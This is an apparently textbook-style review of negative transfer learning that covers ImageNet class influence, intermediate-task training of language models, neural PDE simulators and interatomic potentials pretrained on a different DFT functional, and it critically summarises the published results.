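The source datasets so far have been all-or-nothing choices, but some parts of ImageNet may help a target task while others hurt it. Jain, Salman and colleagues, in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, developed a way to find out which parts do which. They trained 7,540 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, each on a different random half of the 1,000 classes, and then fine-tuned every one on the target task. The influence of a source class C on a target image t is

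influence = (average of f over networks that saw C) − (average of f over networks that did not),

where f is the probability that the fine-tuned network gives to the correct label of t. Averaging over all target images gives the class's overall influence. They considered removing one class at a time, but ImageNet is so repetitive that dropping a single dog breed would hardly change anything.

In a made-up example, the source has four classes and each network trains on two of them. The target image shows a dog, and f is the probability a network gives to "dog".

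| Source classes | f |
| --- | --- |
| Horse, beagle | 0.6 |
| Horse, minivan | 0.3 |
| Horse, jigsaw puzzle | 0.3 |
| Beagle, minivan | 0.8 |
| Beagle, jigsaw puzzle | 0.8 |
| Minivan, jigsaw puzzle | 0.5 |

Networks trained with the horse class average 0.4 and those trained without it average 0.7, so the influence of the class is −0.3. For beagles, the averages are 0.73 with the class and 0.37 without it, and the influence is about +0.37. Minivans and jigsaw puzzles each have an influence of about −0.03.

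Minivans and jigsaw puzzles have small negative influences because every network is trained on exactly two classes. Leaving out either one makes room for another class, and the alternatives are slightly more useful on average. The negative values do not mean that these classes do harm, and in the table, swapping one for the other never changes f. The four influences add up to zero, as they do for any target image when all the subsets are the same size, so some classes will have a negative influence even if every class in the source is useful. Influence ranks the classes against each other, and only actually removing a class can show that it does harm.

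### Removing the harmful classes

Jain and colleagues ranked the ImageNet classes by overall influence on each of 11 target datasets, removed the lowest-ranked ones, pretrained again on the rest and trained a new last layer on the frozen features. As a simple alternative, they kept only the ImageNet classes that a dictionary of word meanings links to the target's labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven targets, averaged over ten runs.

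| Target | Full ImageNet | Harmful classes removed | Change | Related classes only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pet breeds | 83.4 | 87.6 | +4.2 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2 | 83.6 | +2.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.4 | 61.5 | +2.1 | 55.2 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 50.2 | 51.3 | +1.2 | not tested |
| Car models | 39.6 | 40.6 | +1.0 | 21.7 |
| Aircraft models | 36.1 | 36.9 | +0.8 | not tested |
| Flowers | 82.9 | 82.9 | 0.0 | not tested |

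The other four targets gained between 0.3 and 0.8 points. Jain and colleagues tried removing different numbers of classes and report the best results. They also seem to have measured influence on the same test images used to judge the result. Both choices inflate the gains slightly, so those under a point may not be real, but the gains on pets and CIFAR are several times the spread between runs.

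Freezing the features probably makes the choice of classes matter more, since Entezari and colleagues found that fine-tuning every layer with enough images removed most of the difference between whole pretraining datasets.

Jain and colleagues compare parts of ImageNet with the whole, so their gains recover lost benefit but do not show that ImageNet did harm. The frozen features may well have done harm on CIFAR-10, where they reach 83.6% accuracy even after the removal, while a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images typically exceeds 90%.

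### Misleading classes and images

Some of the harmful classes are easy to explain after the fact. The "bookshop" and "jigsaw puzzle" classes had a negative overall influence on CIFAR-10, which has no books or puzzles. Relevant classes can also do harm. "Sorrel horse" was among the most helpful classes for CIFAR-10 overall, because horses are one of its ten classes. But it had a strongly negative influence on one photograph of a dog, which the fine-tuned network often labelled a horse. When Jain and colleagues removed the sorrel horses from ImageNet, the network recognised the dog more often, though removing the class would presumably reduce accuracy on horses.

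A class can also help through its shape or colour alone. The CIFAR-10 images that gained most from "starfish" had similar outlines to starfish, and those that gained most from "rapeseed" were yellow and green.

The same analysis works for individual source images. Including ImageNet's picture of a lawnmower in flight made the network worse at recognising a CIFAR-10 aeroplane of a similar shape. Many of the other harmful images had wrong or ambiguous labels. The most helpful images were often near-copies of pictures in the target's test set, and this leakage makes a source look better than it is.

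Influence predicts the effect of removing a class only roughly. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022), the earlier version, tests this in an appendix on 26 of the 30 pairs of class and image with the most negative influence, pretraining 20 networks without each harmful class. Without the class, the networks classified the image correctly more often in 16 cases, less often in nine and equally often in one. Removing a class also removes over a thousand training images, and losing them can lower accuracy more than the class's misleading features did.

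### The cost of measuring influence

Training each ResNet-18 takes about half an hour on a single V100, an older data-centre chip. Training all 7,540 takes about 3,800 hours, or just under 20 days on eight such chips. The pretrained networks can be reused for any number of target tasks, but each new task requires fine-tuning all of them again. The influences transfer poorly between tasks. When the researchers used the CIFAR-10 influences to choose which classes to remove for other targets, the results were better than chance but without the same gains. The influences transfer much better between networks, and those from ResNet-18 also worked for a ResNet-50.

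Using fewer networks makes the estimates noisier. Jain and colleagues consider 1,000 networks enough for meaningful estimates, which would take about two and a half days on the eight chips. In their appendix, the estimates were still improving at 6,000 networks. Measuring the influence of single images took 71,828 networks, which at half an hour each would take about six months on the eight chips.

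Later research has tried to reduce this computation. TRAK, a general method for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, is designed to need far fewer trained models, and *Selectivity Drives Productivity* (2023) studies efficient ways to prune a source dataset before transfer. Pruning for transfer is harder than ordinary data attribution because one must trace a source image's effect through pretraining and then through fine-tuning on different data.

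For pet breeds, pretraining on only the related ImageNet classes gave 87.2% accuracy, compared with 87.6% from the influence method, and required no extra networks beyond the final one. The same approach lowered accuracy by nearly 18 points on car models, where ImageNet has few classes that match the labels and the network needed the variety of the other classes. An engineer who uses it therefore has to compare the result with full ImageNet, which takes one more pretraining run rather than thousands.

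## Language models trained first on an intermediate task

Krones and others added a second source between ImageNet and the medical target, and the extra stage sometimes made the final model worse. Language researchers have tested the same idea on thousands of pairs of tasks. They start with a language model such as BERT, which learned by predicting hidden words in a large body of text. They train it on a labelled task A, called the intermediate task, then fine-tune it on the target task B.

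Recognising textual entailment (RTE) is the task of deciding whether one passage implies another. The RTE training set has about 2,500 pairs of passages, while MNLI, a dataset for the same kind of task, has about 393,000. An engineer can fine-tune the general model on RTE directly or train it on MNLI first. The no-transfer baseline here is the general model fine-tuned directly on RTE, not a network with random weights. The gain from MNLI is the two-stage model's score minus that baseline's score. A negative gain means training on MNLI first lowered the RTE score, even if the general pretraining helped.

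### How often the extra stage does harm

Early results were mixed. *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (2018) reports that three intermediate tasks improved BERT: MNLI, QQP (judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing), and a sentence-similarity task. The other tasks made BERT worse, and text-generation tasks such as machine translation made it much worse.

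*Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues, 2020) tested 11 intermediate tasks with ten target tasks. The study used RoBERTa-large, a stronger successor to BERT, tuned the step size for each task and averaged three runs. In 62 of the 110 pairs (56%), the model did worse than the baseline, which skipped the intermediate task.

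| Intermediate task | Content | Average change in target score | Targets that got worse (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosmos QA | Commonsense questions about blog posts | +2.6 | 3 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation | +2.0 | 1 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense questions | +1.9 | 3 |
| MNLI | Entailment | +0.7 | 5 |
| SciTail | Entailment from science exams | +0.2 | 4 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | −0.4 | 5 |
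| QA-SRL | Questions about verbs | −1.3 | 5 |
| QAMR | Questions about sentence structure | −1.8 | 8 |
| QQP | Duplicate questions | −7.1 | 8 |
| SocialIQA | Questions about social situations | −7.9 | 10 |
| CCG | Grammatical tagging | −9.9 | 10 |

The last three sources caused every loss of more than eight points. SocialIQA is a surprising member of this group because the other commonsense tasks were the best sources. QQP had helped BERT in 2018, so a source that helps one general model can hurt another.

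Many of the smaller losses may be unrelated to mismatch. Training on CommonsenseQA twice in a row lowered the score by 1.6 points, even though no source could match that target better. Losses also varied by target, with scores falling for 27 of 33 source-target pairs on the three targets with the most training data, compared with 18 of 55 on five of the smaller ones. On another target, the baseline was already 99.1, leaving little room for improvement.

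Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, ran a larger study with a smaller BERT model, covering 33 tasks in three classes (classification, question answering and word-by-word tagging) and 3,267 combinations of source, target and amount of data. With full training data and both tasks from the same class, training on the source first lowered the target score in 42 of 110 classification pairs, 32 of 110 question-answering pairs and 54 of 110 tagging pairs, or 39% overall. Most of the tagging losses were tiny. When they cut every target to 1,000 examples, the best source from the same class improved the score by an average of 47% relative to the baseline, compared with 5.4% at full size.

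Negative transfer still occurred when target data were scarce. In *What to Pre-Train on?*, Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021) also limited each target task to 1,000 examples. They trained adapters, small layers added to a frozen RoBERTa network, on 42 source tasks and 11 target tasks. Training on the source task first improved target performance in 243 of the 462 pairs and reduced it in 203 (44%).

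Schulte, Hamborg and Akbik (2024), in *Less is More*, got a more favourable result from about 12,000 source-target pairs. They fine-tuned a multilingual BERT on 1,553 sources from Hugging Face and eight targets with 1,000 examples each. Most sources helped on seven of the eight targets, even though a program had guessed which columns held the labels, sometimes wrongly. The multilingual model may have had more room for improvement than RoBERTa because it spreads its capacity over many languages.

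Mohapatra and Mohapatra (2022), in *The (In)Effectiveness of Intermediate Task Training For Domain Adaptation and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, concluded that skipping the intermediate task is better for most tasks. They compared the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six target tasks, and intermediate training lowered performance in 12 of the 18 comparisons. Training first on film reviews reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on spam text messages from 73% to 55%, while training first on film genres raised BERT's accuracy on classifying emotions from 83% to 89%.

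This is weak evidence. About 87% of the messages in the standard spam collection are legitimate, so a program that labelled every message legitimate would probably have beaten all six spam models. The intermediate stage also lasted 100 passes through the data, against ten for the target. (Stopping source training earlier is one of the remedies in a later section.)

### Good sources and bad sources

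*Where to start?* (Choshen, Venezian and colleagues, 2022) argues that these losses depend mostly on the starting model, and much less on how different task A is from task B. Choshen, Venezian and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on each of 22 English classification datasets, used each model as a starting point for all 22, and averaged five runs. They also tested 66 fine-tuned RoBERTa models from Hugging Face on 14 of the targets. Most starting points were worse than plain RoBERTa, and about one in six was better. The good ones, such as the MNLI model, tended to be good for many targets.

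If a model's quality hardly depends on the target task, an engineer can measure it once, on any convenient task. Choshen and colleagues train only a linear classifier for MNLI on the candidate model's frozen features, then subtract the accuracy plain RoBERTa reaches in the same way. This method, called linear probing, takes little compute because it trains one small layer, and it measures how much useful information the features already contain. Thaker and colleagues used it on image models.

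Probe scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the downloaded models' average gains. The rank correlation was lower, at 0.51, so the probe orders the models only roughly. Fine-tuning just the model with the best probe score gave results 2.3 points below the best of the 66 models on average, and 12 points below on one target. Fine-tuning the top three and keeping the best reduced the average gap to 0.34 points, and the gap never exceeded 1.62.

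Larger source training sets strengthened both positive and negative transfer. As the source training set grew from 50 to 3,200 examples, MNLI became more helpful and QQP more harmful.

However, the quality of a source dataset depends on the model and even on the training run. The average gain from a source did not correlate between the language models RoBERTa, BERT and T5, although MNLI was the best source for all three. Choshen and colleagues trained 20 models on MNLI, and their accuracy on MNLI itself ranged only from 86.5% to 87.5%. As starting points for other tasks, the same models had average scores ranging from 74.5 to 79.

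Forgetting could explain why a source hurts nearly every target. Pruksachatkun and colleagues found that target scores rose and fell with scores on tests that resemble RoBERTa's original training, such as spotting a swapped pair of words. Harmful sources lowered scores on these tests, while helpful ones did not. After training on QQP, RoBERTa scored 0.7 on a part-of-speech test where it normally scores 98.1, even though it received fresh training for that test. A network that fails such an easy task has probably lost general abilities that any target would need.

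### Evidence that similarity matters

Similarity between source and target has a clear effect in Choshen and colleagues' own results. The table gives the average gain in points for groups of sources and targets. The entailment datasets share a task, the Twitter datasets share a type of text, and the general group is a mixture.

| Source group | General targets | Entailment targets | Twitter targets |
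| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | −0.37 | −2.68 | −0.54 |
| Entailment | +1.26 | +0.63 | −0.03 |
| Twitter | −0.40 | −2.39 | +0.53 |

Within the entailment and Twitter groups, the two matched source-target combinations average +0.58 and the two mismatched ones −1.21, so matching adds about 1.8 points. Using entailment sources instead of Twitter sources for both kinds of target adds about 1.2. On the general targets, however, entailment sources did better than general sources, and better than they did on entailment targets. The probe ranks individual sources, and group averages also hide the differences between them.

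Choshen and colleagues consider similarity secondary partly because of a formula that predicts every gain from one number per source and two per target, with no term for particular pairings. Its mean squared error was 4.2, compared with 9.6 when they shuffled the gains before fitting. But that still means the formula typically misses by about two points, which is more than most of the averages in the table. Some of that error is noise between runs, and some may be due to similarity.

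Their 22 tasks were also fairly similar, since all were English classification. Poth and colleagues used a wider range of tasks. The table shows some of their scores, out of 100, on three target tasks.

| Intermediate task | Finding names in text | Reading comprehension with arithmetic | Sentence similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.7 | 43.4 | 87.4 |
| Tagging words by meaning | 87.5 | 28.0 | 39.1 |
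| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 86.1 | 59.8 | 89.1 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 85.6 | 44.0 | 89.3 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 32.3 | 14.7 | 85.9 |

The word-tagging task is a good source for finding names, which is also word-by-word tagging, but a terrible one for sentence similarity, so no single quality score for it could predict both results. SNLI and MNLI are the same kind of task, yet training on SNLI first ruined the model for finding names and training on MNLI did not. Some results therefore depend on similarity to the target task and others on the quality of the source. A study limited to classification would miss most of the cases in which similarity matters.

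The studies also answer different questions. Ranking sources by average gain identifies those that are safe for most targets, while similarity is a useful guide to the best source for a particular target. Poth and colleagues chose three candidates per target using methods that compare only the datasets' texts, and the best of the three came within about 1% of the best source available. Schulte and colleagues found that the best sources were generally of the same task type as the target, except for their one Japanese target, where the best sources were mostly in Japanese.

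### An experiment that would separate the two explanations

Researchers can distinguish the explanations by testing the same sources on very different targets. If transfer depends on source quality, the sources should rank in the same order for every target. The ranking should change if transfer depends on similarity, with tagging sources best for tagging and entailment sources best for entailment.

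A controlled test would give every source the same number of examples and training steps, and repeat each run several times, because starting from one MNLI model instead of another can change the result by more than four points. It would also use the same texts for every task. For example, researchers could label one set of film reviews for sentiment, parts of speech and topic, so that any difference between the three sources came from the task and not the writing.

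A second version of each run could mix the original hidden-word training into the intermediate stage to prevent forgetting. If QQP then no longer harmed any target, forgetting caused the harm. If a source still harmed targets, but only dissimilar ones, a conflict between the tasks caused it.

Vu and colleagues did part of this by cutting both source and target to 1,000 examples. Sentence similarity was then the best source for six of the 11 classification targets, four of them entailment tasks, which favours quality as the explanation. But with full-sized sources and small targets, related tasks were more often the best source. The larger sources had presumably taught the model more about their own task, so the answer may depend on how long the intermediate stage lasts.

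### Larger and newer models

There is little direct evidence on current large models. A proper test would train a large model on a mismatched task or language, fine-tune it on the target, and compare it with the same model fine-tuned on the target alone. Most of the relevant work from 2025 and 2026 either skips fine-tuning on the target or uses well-matched text.

Several studies show that training on an intermediate task can make a language model a worse starting point for another task. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) covers 24 pairs of very different tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation, on Qwen2 and on Llama models with one and seven billion parameters. Fine-tuning on one task generally lowered the score on the other. The drop was larger when the two tasks relied on more of the same internal components,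 whereas a simple mismatch explanation would predict a smaller drop. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) reports less consistent harm in Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models tested on other tasks and languages after fine-tuning on one. Every target language gained on average, and some of the effects on other tasks were positive and large.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports little to moderate forgetting in Qwen2.5 models pretrained further on code or mathematics, and more forgetting in the mathematics models than in the code models. In all three studies, training on the target might have repaired the damage.

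For mismatched languages, the best measurements come from Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*. They trained models with two billion parameters on two languages at once, half the text from each, and counted the tokens needed to match a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. Their score is

2 − (tokens for the two-language model) / (42 billion).

Half of the 84 billion tokens are in the target language, so a score of zero means that the second language neither helped nor hurt. The average was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that do not. If these averages are on the same scale as the formula, the two-language model needed about 12% more target-language text than the one-language model in the first case and about 20% more in the second.

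English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 target languages, so here too some sources help many targets, though similarity still matters. Longpre and colleagues trained on both languages together, however, and training on one after the other could cause more forgetting, or less interference at the end of training.

Work on continued pretraining, where a model reads more text before its final fine-tuning, suggests that forgetting is one cause of harm. *EvoLM* (2025) reports that extra domain text can make a model forget general knowledge and do worse on later tasks, and recommends mixing in about 5% general text. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes a 2026 result by Kotha and Liang, who mixed general text into fine-tuning itself. This improved scores on the target task, in the best case by as much as doubling the target data would have. If an intermediate task does harm, an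 engineer could therefore try mixing in general text before looking for a better-matched source.

Even well-matched text does not guarantee a gain. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) further trained eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on up to 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. A judge model preferred the adapted models' answers to the originals', while multiple-choice accuracy improved more slowly. On 180 health conversations scored against doctors' criteria, only two of the eight finished with higher scores than their unadapted versions. A test of mismatched text would need a matched run like this as a control, since some of the loss might come from extra training of any kind.

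It is also unclear whether larger models are harmed less. Longpre and colleagues found that the penalty for adding languages shrank as models grew. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites a 2023 finding that forgetting got worse as models grew from one to seven billion parameters, and *Donors and Recipients* reports slightly more frequent harm in medium-sized models than in small or large ones. These results concern different kinds of training, and none includes later fine-tuning on the target, so they do not show how many points a large model would lose from a mismatched intermediate stage.

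## Physics models pretrained on other equations or approximations

In physics, an equation generates each dataset, so researchers can write down exactly how the source and target differ. Language tasks, by contrast, differ in so many ways at once that it is hard to isolate why one is a bad source for another.

### Neural simulators

A partial differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes at each point in space. Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow along a line, is

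u_t = −u u_x + ν u_xx.

Here u is the fluid's speed, u_t is its rate of change over time, u_x and u_xx are the slope and curvature of u along the line, and ν is the viscosity. The first term describes fast fluid running into the slower fluid ahead of it, which steepens the profile towards a shock. The second term smooths the profile. A conventional solver stores u at many grid points, computes the change over a tiny time step and repeats. Fine grids and short steps require a lot of computation, especially for an engineer who needs thousands of simulations.

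A neural simulator is a network that predicts the next stored snapshot directly from one or more earlier ones. It is trained on trajectories, each a sequence of snapshots from one simulated run. To simulate a longer period, the engineer feeds each prediction back in as the next input. This process is called a rollout, and errors usually grow as it continues. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Park, Koric and colleagues, 2026) compared errors over short and full rollouts for 144 trained simulators. The full-rollout error was larger in 140 of them, and the median ratio of full-rollout to short-rollout error was about 2.

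The training trajectories must come from the compute-intensive solver. Si and Yan (2026) note in *RD-JEPA* that changing one term of the equation may require a new set of simulations. Solutions of other equations are attractive proxies because large public collections already exist and many equations share terms. Burgers' equation, for example, shares its steepening term with the Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation for shallow-water waves and its smoothing term with the heat equation.

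### Holding out one equation

Farazpay and Bora (2026), in *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*, tested such proxies with five equations in one dimension.

| Equation | Rate of change u_t |
| --- | --- |
| Heat | ν u_xx |
| Advection–diffusion | −c u_x + ν u_xx |
| Burgers | −u u_x + ν u_xx |
| KdV | −u u_x − δ u_xxx |
| Allen–Cahn | ε u_xx + u − u³ |

They held out Burgers' equation as the target and pretrained the same small network, with the same training budget, on one of four sources:

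- **Related physics:** pairs of successive snapshots from the other four equations.
- **A random function:** smooth inputs paired with the outputs of one fixed, random, smooth function. The network has a consistent rule to learn, but the rule has no physical meaning.
- **Unrelated pairs:** smooth inputs paired with independent smooth outputs, so there is no rule to learn.
- **Pure noise:** random inputs paired with random outputs.

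They then fine-tuned each network on M target trajectories, with M between 1 and 16, and compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same trajectories. They repeated the experiment with KdV and Allen–Cahn as targets. The table shows the rollout error at M = 16, averaged over 15 runs. The error is the length of the difference between the predicted and true fields, divided by the length of the true field, so predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1.

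| Pretraining source | Burgers | KdV | Allen–Cahn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (from scratch) | 0.094 | 0.427 | 0.055 |
| Related physics | 0.186 | 0.473 | 0.185 |
| Random function | 0.088 | 0.428 | 0.048 |
| Unrelated pairs | 0.79 | 0.797 | 1.184 |
| Pure noise | 0.95 | 0.994 | 1.370 |

Pretraining on related physics gave higher error than training from scratch on all three targets. The error doubled on Burgers, more than tripled on Allen–Cahn and rose by 11% on KdV, and the confidence intervals did not overlap on any of them. This is negative transfer in the strict sense. Pretraining on the random function made no detectable difference on Burgers or KdV and helped slightly on Allen–Cahn. After pretraining on the two sources with no rule to learn, the network did about as well as predicting zero, or worse.

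Pretraining on related physics did harm only as target data accumulated. With one Burgers trajectory, the error was 0.365 after pretraining and 0.419 from scratch, a difference within the noise. On KdV, pretraining clearly helped with one trajectory (0.525 against 0.632) but did harm with four. Going from one Burgers trajectory to 16 cut the error by 78% for the network trained from scratch and by only 49% for the pretrained one.

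### Are the starting weights easy to adapt?

Farazpay and Bora's results fit neither of two common explanations of why pretraining works. Pretraining on related physics did not perform best, as it should have if the relevance of the source mattered most. Pretraining on the random function did not clearly beat training from scratch, as it should have if learning rich features from any consistent task were enough. Relevance still had some value, since related physics did far better than noise.

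They suggest instead that transfer depends on "basin compatibility", meaning whether pretraining leaves the weights in a region from which fine-tuning can easily reach a good solution for the target. Weights suited to the other four equations may be hard to adapt to the steepening shocks in Burgers' equation, while weights fitted to a random smooth function may be no harder to adapt than random weights. To check whether the pretrained network just needed more fine-tuning, they tripled the number of fine-tuning passes at M = 16, but the errors stayed at 0.186 and 0.094.

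This explanation is weak because adaptability is inferred from the same final errors it is meant to explain. An independent test would measure something about the weights before fine-tuning, or look for a loss barrier between the two solutions, as Ganesh and colleagues did for speech-recognition models. Without such a test, nobody could use basin compatibility to choose a source in advance.

Another, simpler cause may be that the source equations give the network conflicting targets. The network receives one snapshot at a time, and the same smooth wave could come from several of the equations. Under the heat equation it would shrink in place, while under advection–diffusion it would also drift sideways. The best single prediction is a compromise that is wrong for both. The random function avoids this conflict because it always gives the same output for the same input. Related physics would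 then be a poor source because the four equations contradict each other, rather than because any one of them is a bad match for Burgers. Pretraining on each equation separately would test this.

Another of their experiments counts somewhat against it. They built networks that take example trajectories of the target equation as an extra input, which should let the network identify the equation. The error of these networks barely changed as the number of examples grew, and networks trained from scratch overtook them by M = 2. Farazpay and Bora suspect that with only four source equations, the networks learned to reproduce those four and made little use of the examples.

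They limit their conclusions to four source families, modest target data and one spatial dimension. They leave open whether the pattern holds for physics foundation models, large networks pretrained on many kinds of simulation.

### Evidence from larger models

Farazpay and Bora cite one earlier result as consistent with theirs. In *Physics-informed Temporal Alignment for Auto-regressive PDE Foundation Models*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that, on equations unlike those used for pretraining, fine-tuned foundation models generally do worse than models trained from scratch. The results in that paper are more mixed. The table gives the error after the longest training run, on the same kind of scale as before, where predicting zero scores 1.

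| Target | Network size (parameters) | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burgers | 7 million | 0.00455 | 0.00419 |
| Burgers | 30 million | 0.00304 | 0.00383 |
| Shallow water | 7 million | 1.011 | 1.000 |
| Shallow water | 30 million | 0.992 | 0.994 |

The shallow-water rows are uninformative because all four networks did about as well as one that always predicts zero. On Burgers' equation, pretraining hurt the smaller network and helped the larger one. In a separate test with the larger network, fine-tuning beat training from scratch by 14% to 30% at all five training set sizes, which ranged from 10 to 1,000 samples. These results give little support to a general rule that pretraining fails on unfamiliar equations.

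*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five foundation-model designs on eight kinds of dynamics, comparing each pretrained network with one of the same size trained from scratch. Pretraining increased the error in 15 of the 40 pairs of design and equation (37.5%). A larger pretrained network was also worse than the smallest one in a quarter of the cases tested, so increasing model size alone does not fix the problem.

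Park and colleagues' results look more favourable. On seven datasets with different amounts of target data, at least one of four fine-tuned foundation models beat both networks trained from scratch in 26 of 30 short-rollout comparisons. But four models have more chances to win than two, and the scratch networks had different designs. The count shows that an engineer who can try several foundation models will usually find one that beats training from scratch, but not that pretraining helped each model. Beating the scratch networks also did not guarantee a usable simulator. Over short rollouts, 104 of the 144 trained simulators had an error smaller than the natural variation of the field they predicted, but only 53 did over full rollouts.

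The clearest success comes from a narrower family of equations. Si and Yan pretrained a network on five reaction–diffusion systems, in which substances spread through space and react with each other. They then adapted it to three systems whose reaction terms were absent from pretraining, using one, five or ten trajectories. In all nine combinations of system and trajectory count, the pretrained network had a lower average error than the same architecture trained from scratch. It also beat five other designs trained from scratch, although one practically tied with it in one case. Si and Yan gave the scratch version the same number of updates, which may have been too few, and they used a single pretraining run.

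Their setup differs from Farazpay and Bora's in two ways that might matter. All eight of their systems combine diffusion with a local reaction, whereas KdV has no diffusion and the heat equation has no reaction. Their network also receives four successive snapshots, from which it can infer how the system is evolving. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

Another way to avoid conflict is to transfer only the part that the equations share. *Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators* (2026) describes a simulator with a separate network for each physical process. Reusing the network for convection, the transport of a quantity by the flow, improved results when moving from compressible to incompressible fluids and vice versa. By contrast, *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (2026) reports that models pretrained mostly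 on fluids gave limited gains on shock waves and fractures. Pretraining could help when target data were scarce, but the benefit shrank as the amount of data grew.

### Using the equation itself

An engineer who knows the target equation can also use it directly, by adding a penalty to the loss whenever a predicted step violates the equation. Farazpay and Bora tested this penalty in a separate experiment, with training and test runs from the same equation. It reduced the one-step error on Burgers' equation 3.4-fold compared with the best of several generic ways to prevent overfitting, with an equal tuning budget for both approaches.

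However, the equation itself can be mismatched. On a coarse grid, features too small for the grid still affect the larger ones, so the true coarse field no longer obeys the original equation. On the coarsest grids, the penalty raised the errors for Burgers and KdV to five to six times the baseline's. As with a projection that removes a needed direction, more data cannot remove this error, because the training objective is wrong.

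### Potentials from two quantum-mechanical approximations

Chemists simulate materials by computing the forces on every atom, moving the atoms slightly and repeating. Density functional theory, the standard quantum-mechanical method, gives the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and the forces follow from how that energy changes as atoms move. Its accuracy depends on the functional, a formula that approximates how electrons interact. Most large databases use an older functional called PBE. In one test on 987 compounds, the average error in the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms was 194 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom with PBE and 84 meV per atom with a newer functional, SCAN. A revised version, r²SCAN, is now a preferred choice, but *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports that it takes several times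 as much computation as PBE.

Neural networks called interatomic potentials learn to predict these energies and forces with a tiny fraction of the compute. *Cross-functional transferability in foundation machine learning interatomic potentials* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining on plentiful PBE data before fine-tuning on scarce r²SCAN data was useless or harmful without one small correction, even though the two functionals describe the same atoms.

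The starting model was CHGNet, a potential pretrained on about 1.6 million structures with PBE energies, some with a standard adjustment for certain metals. The target dataset had about 238,000 structures with r²SCAN energies. Total energies from the two functionals differed by up to 70 electronvolts per atom, more than 2,000 times the typical error of a good potential. Their correlation was only 0.09, which would usually mean that one would be almost no help in predicting the other.

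Most of this difference has no physical meaning. Each functional measures total energy from its own arbitrary zero, much as two maps might measure height from different sea levels. Only differences in energy affect how a material behaves. An invented example with one lithium and one oxygen atom shows the effect, in electronvolts:

| | Cheaper functional | More accurate functional |
| --- | --- | --- |
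| Reference energy of lithium | −2 | −4 |
| Reference energy of oxygen | −5 | −12 |
| Total energy of the pair | −10 | −19.1 |
| Total minus reference energies | −3 | −3.1 |

The totals differ by 9.1 electronvolts, but the part due to the interaction between the atoms differs by only 0.1. The correlation was low because the offset differs between elements, and so varies with each material's composition. The same offset for every material would not have lowered it. When Huang and colleagues subtracted a fitted reference energy for each element, the correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.93.

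CHGNet already predicts energy as the sum of a reference value for each element in the material and a neural network's estimate of the interactions. Before fine-tuning, the correction replaces the reference values with new ones fitted to the r²SCAN energies by linear regression. The table compares the average errors on held-out materials. Decomposition energy measures how stable a compound is compared with the alternatives its elements could form.

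| Training method | Energy (meV/atom) | Force (meV/Å) | Stress (GPa) | Magnetic moment (μB) | Decomposition energy (meV/atom) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch, r²SCAN references | 27 | 45 | 0.239 | 0.019 | 37.4 |
| Pretrained, PBE references adjusted during training | 26 | 54 | 0.266 | 0.027 | 41.2 |
| Pretrained, PBE references fixed | 26 | 52 | 0.257 | 0.026 | 38.5 |
| Pretrained, r²SCAN references | 17 | 38 | 0.167 | 0.023 | 23.7 |

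Compared with training from scratch, pretraining without the correction barely changed the energy error and raised the force error by 16% to 20%. Pretraining with the correction lowered the energy error by 37% and the force error by 16%. All the pretrained runs used the same source data, target data and network.

The force errors increased because of the training process. The offset itself has no effect on forces, since it depends only on which atoms are present and does not change when they move. With the old references, the network started with enormous energy errors, and its gradients in the first pass through the data were at least ten times as large as with the new ones. Huang and colleagues argue that the resulting large updates pushed the weights into poor regions where they became stuck. Letting the reference values adjust during training did not prevent this, presumably because the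 network's weights were changing at the same time. With the uncorrected models, an atom also drifted implausibly far, more than 6 ångströms from its nearest neighbour, in 30 to 40 of 34,927 simulations that let a structure settle.

Huang and colleagues attribute the harm to weak correlation between the source and target. The raw numbers are weakly correlated, but this explanation is misleading about the physics because the correction added no new information about how atoms interact. A hospital that compared two datasets by their labels could make the same mistake if one dataset recorded a blood marker in different units. Tahir and colleagues prove that a standard distance between datasets can be arbitrarily large even for an excellent proxy, and their proof depends on a similar change in the labels.

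Even with the correction, the model trained from scratch still best predicted magnetic moments, which measure how strongly each atom acts as a magnet, with an error of 0.019 against 0.023. This is a small case of negative transfer, though the difference might be chance, because the paper reports one figure for each method without the spread between runs. The overall benefit is better supported, because the corrected method also had the lowest energy, force and stress errors on two further datasets, one of them computed with a third functional.

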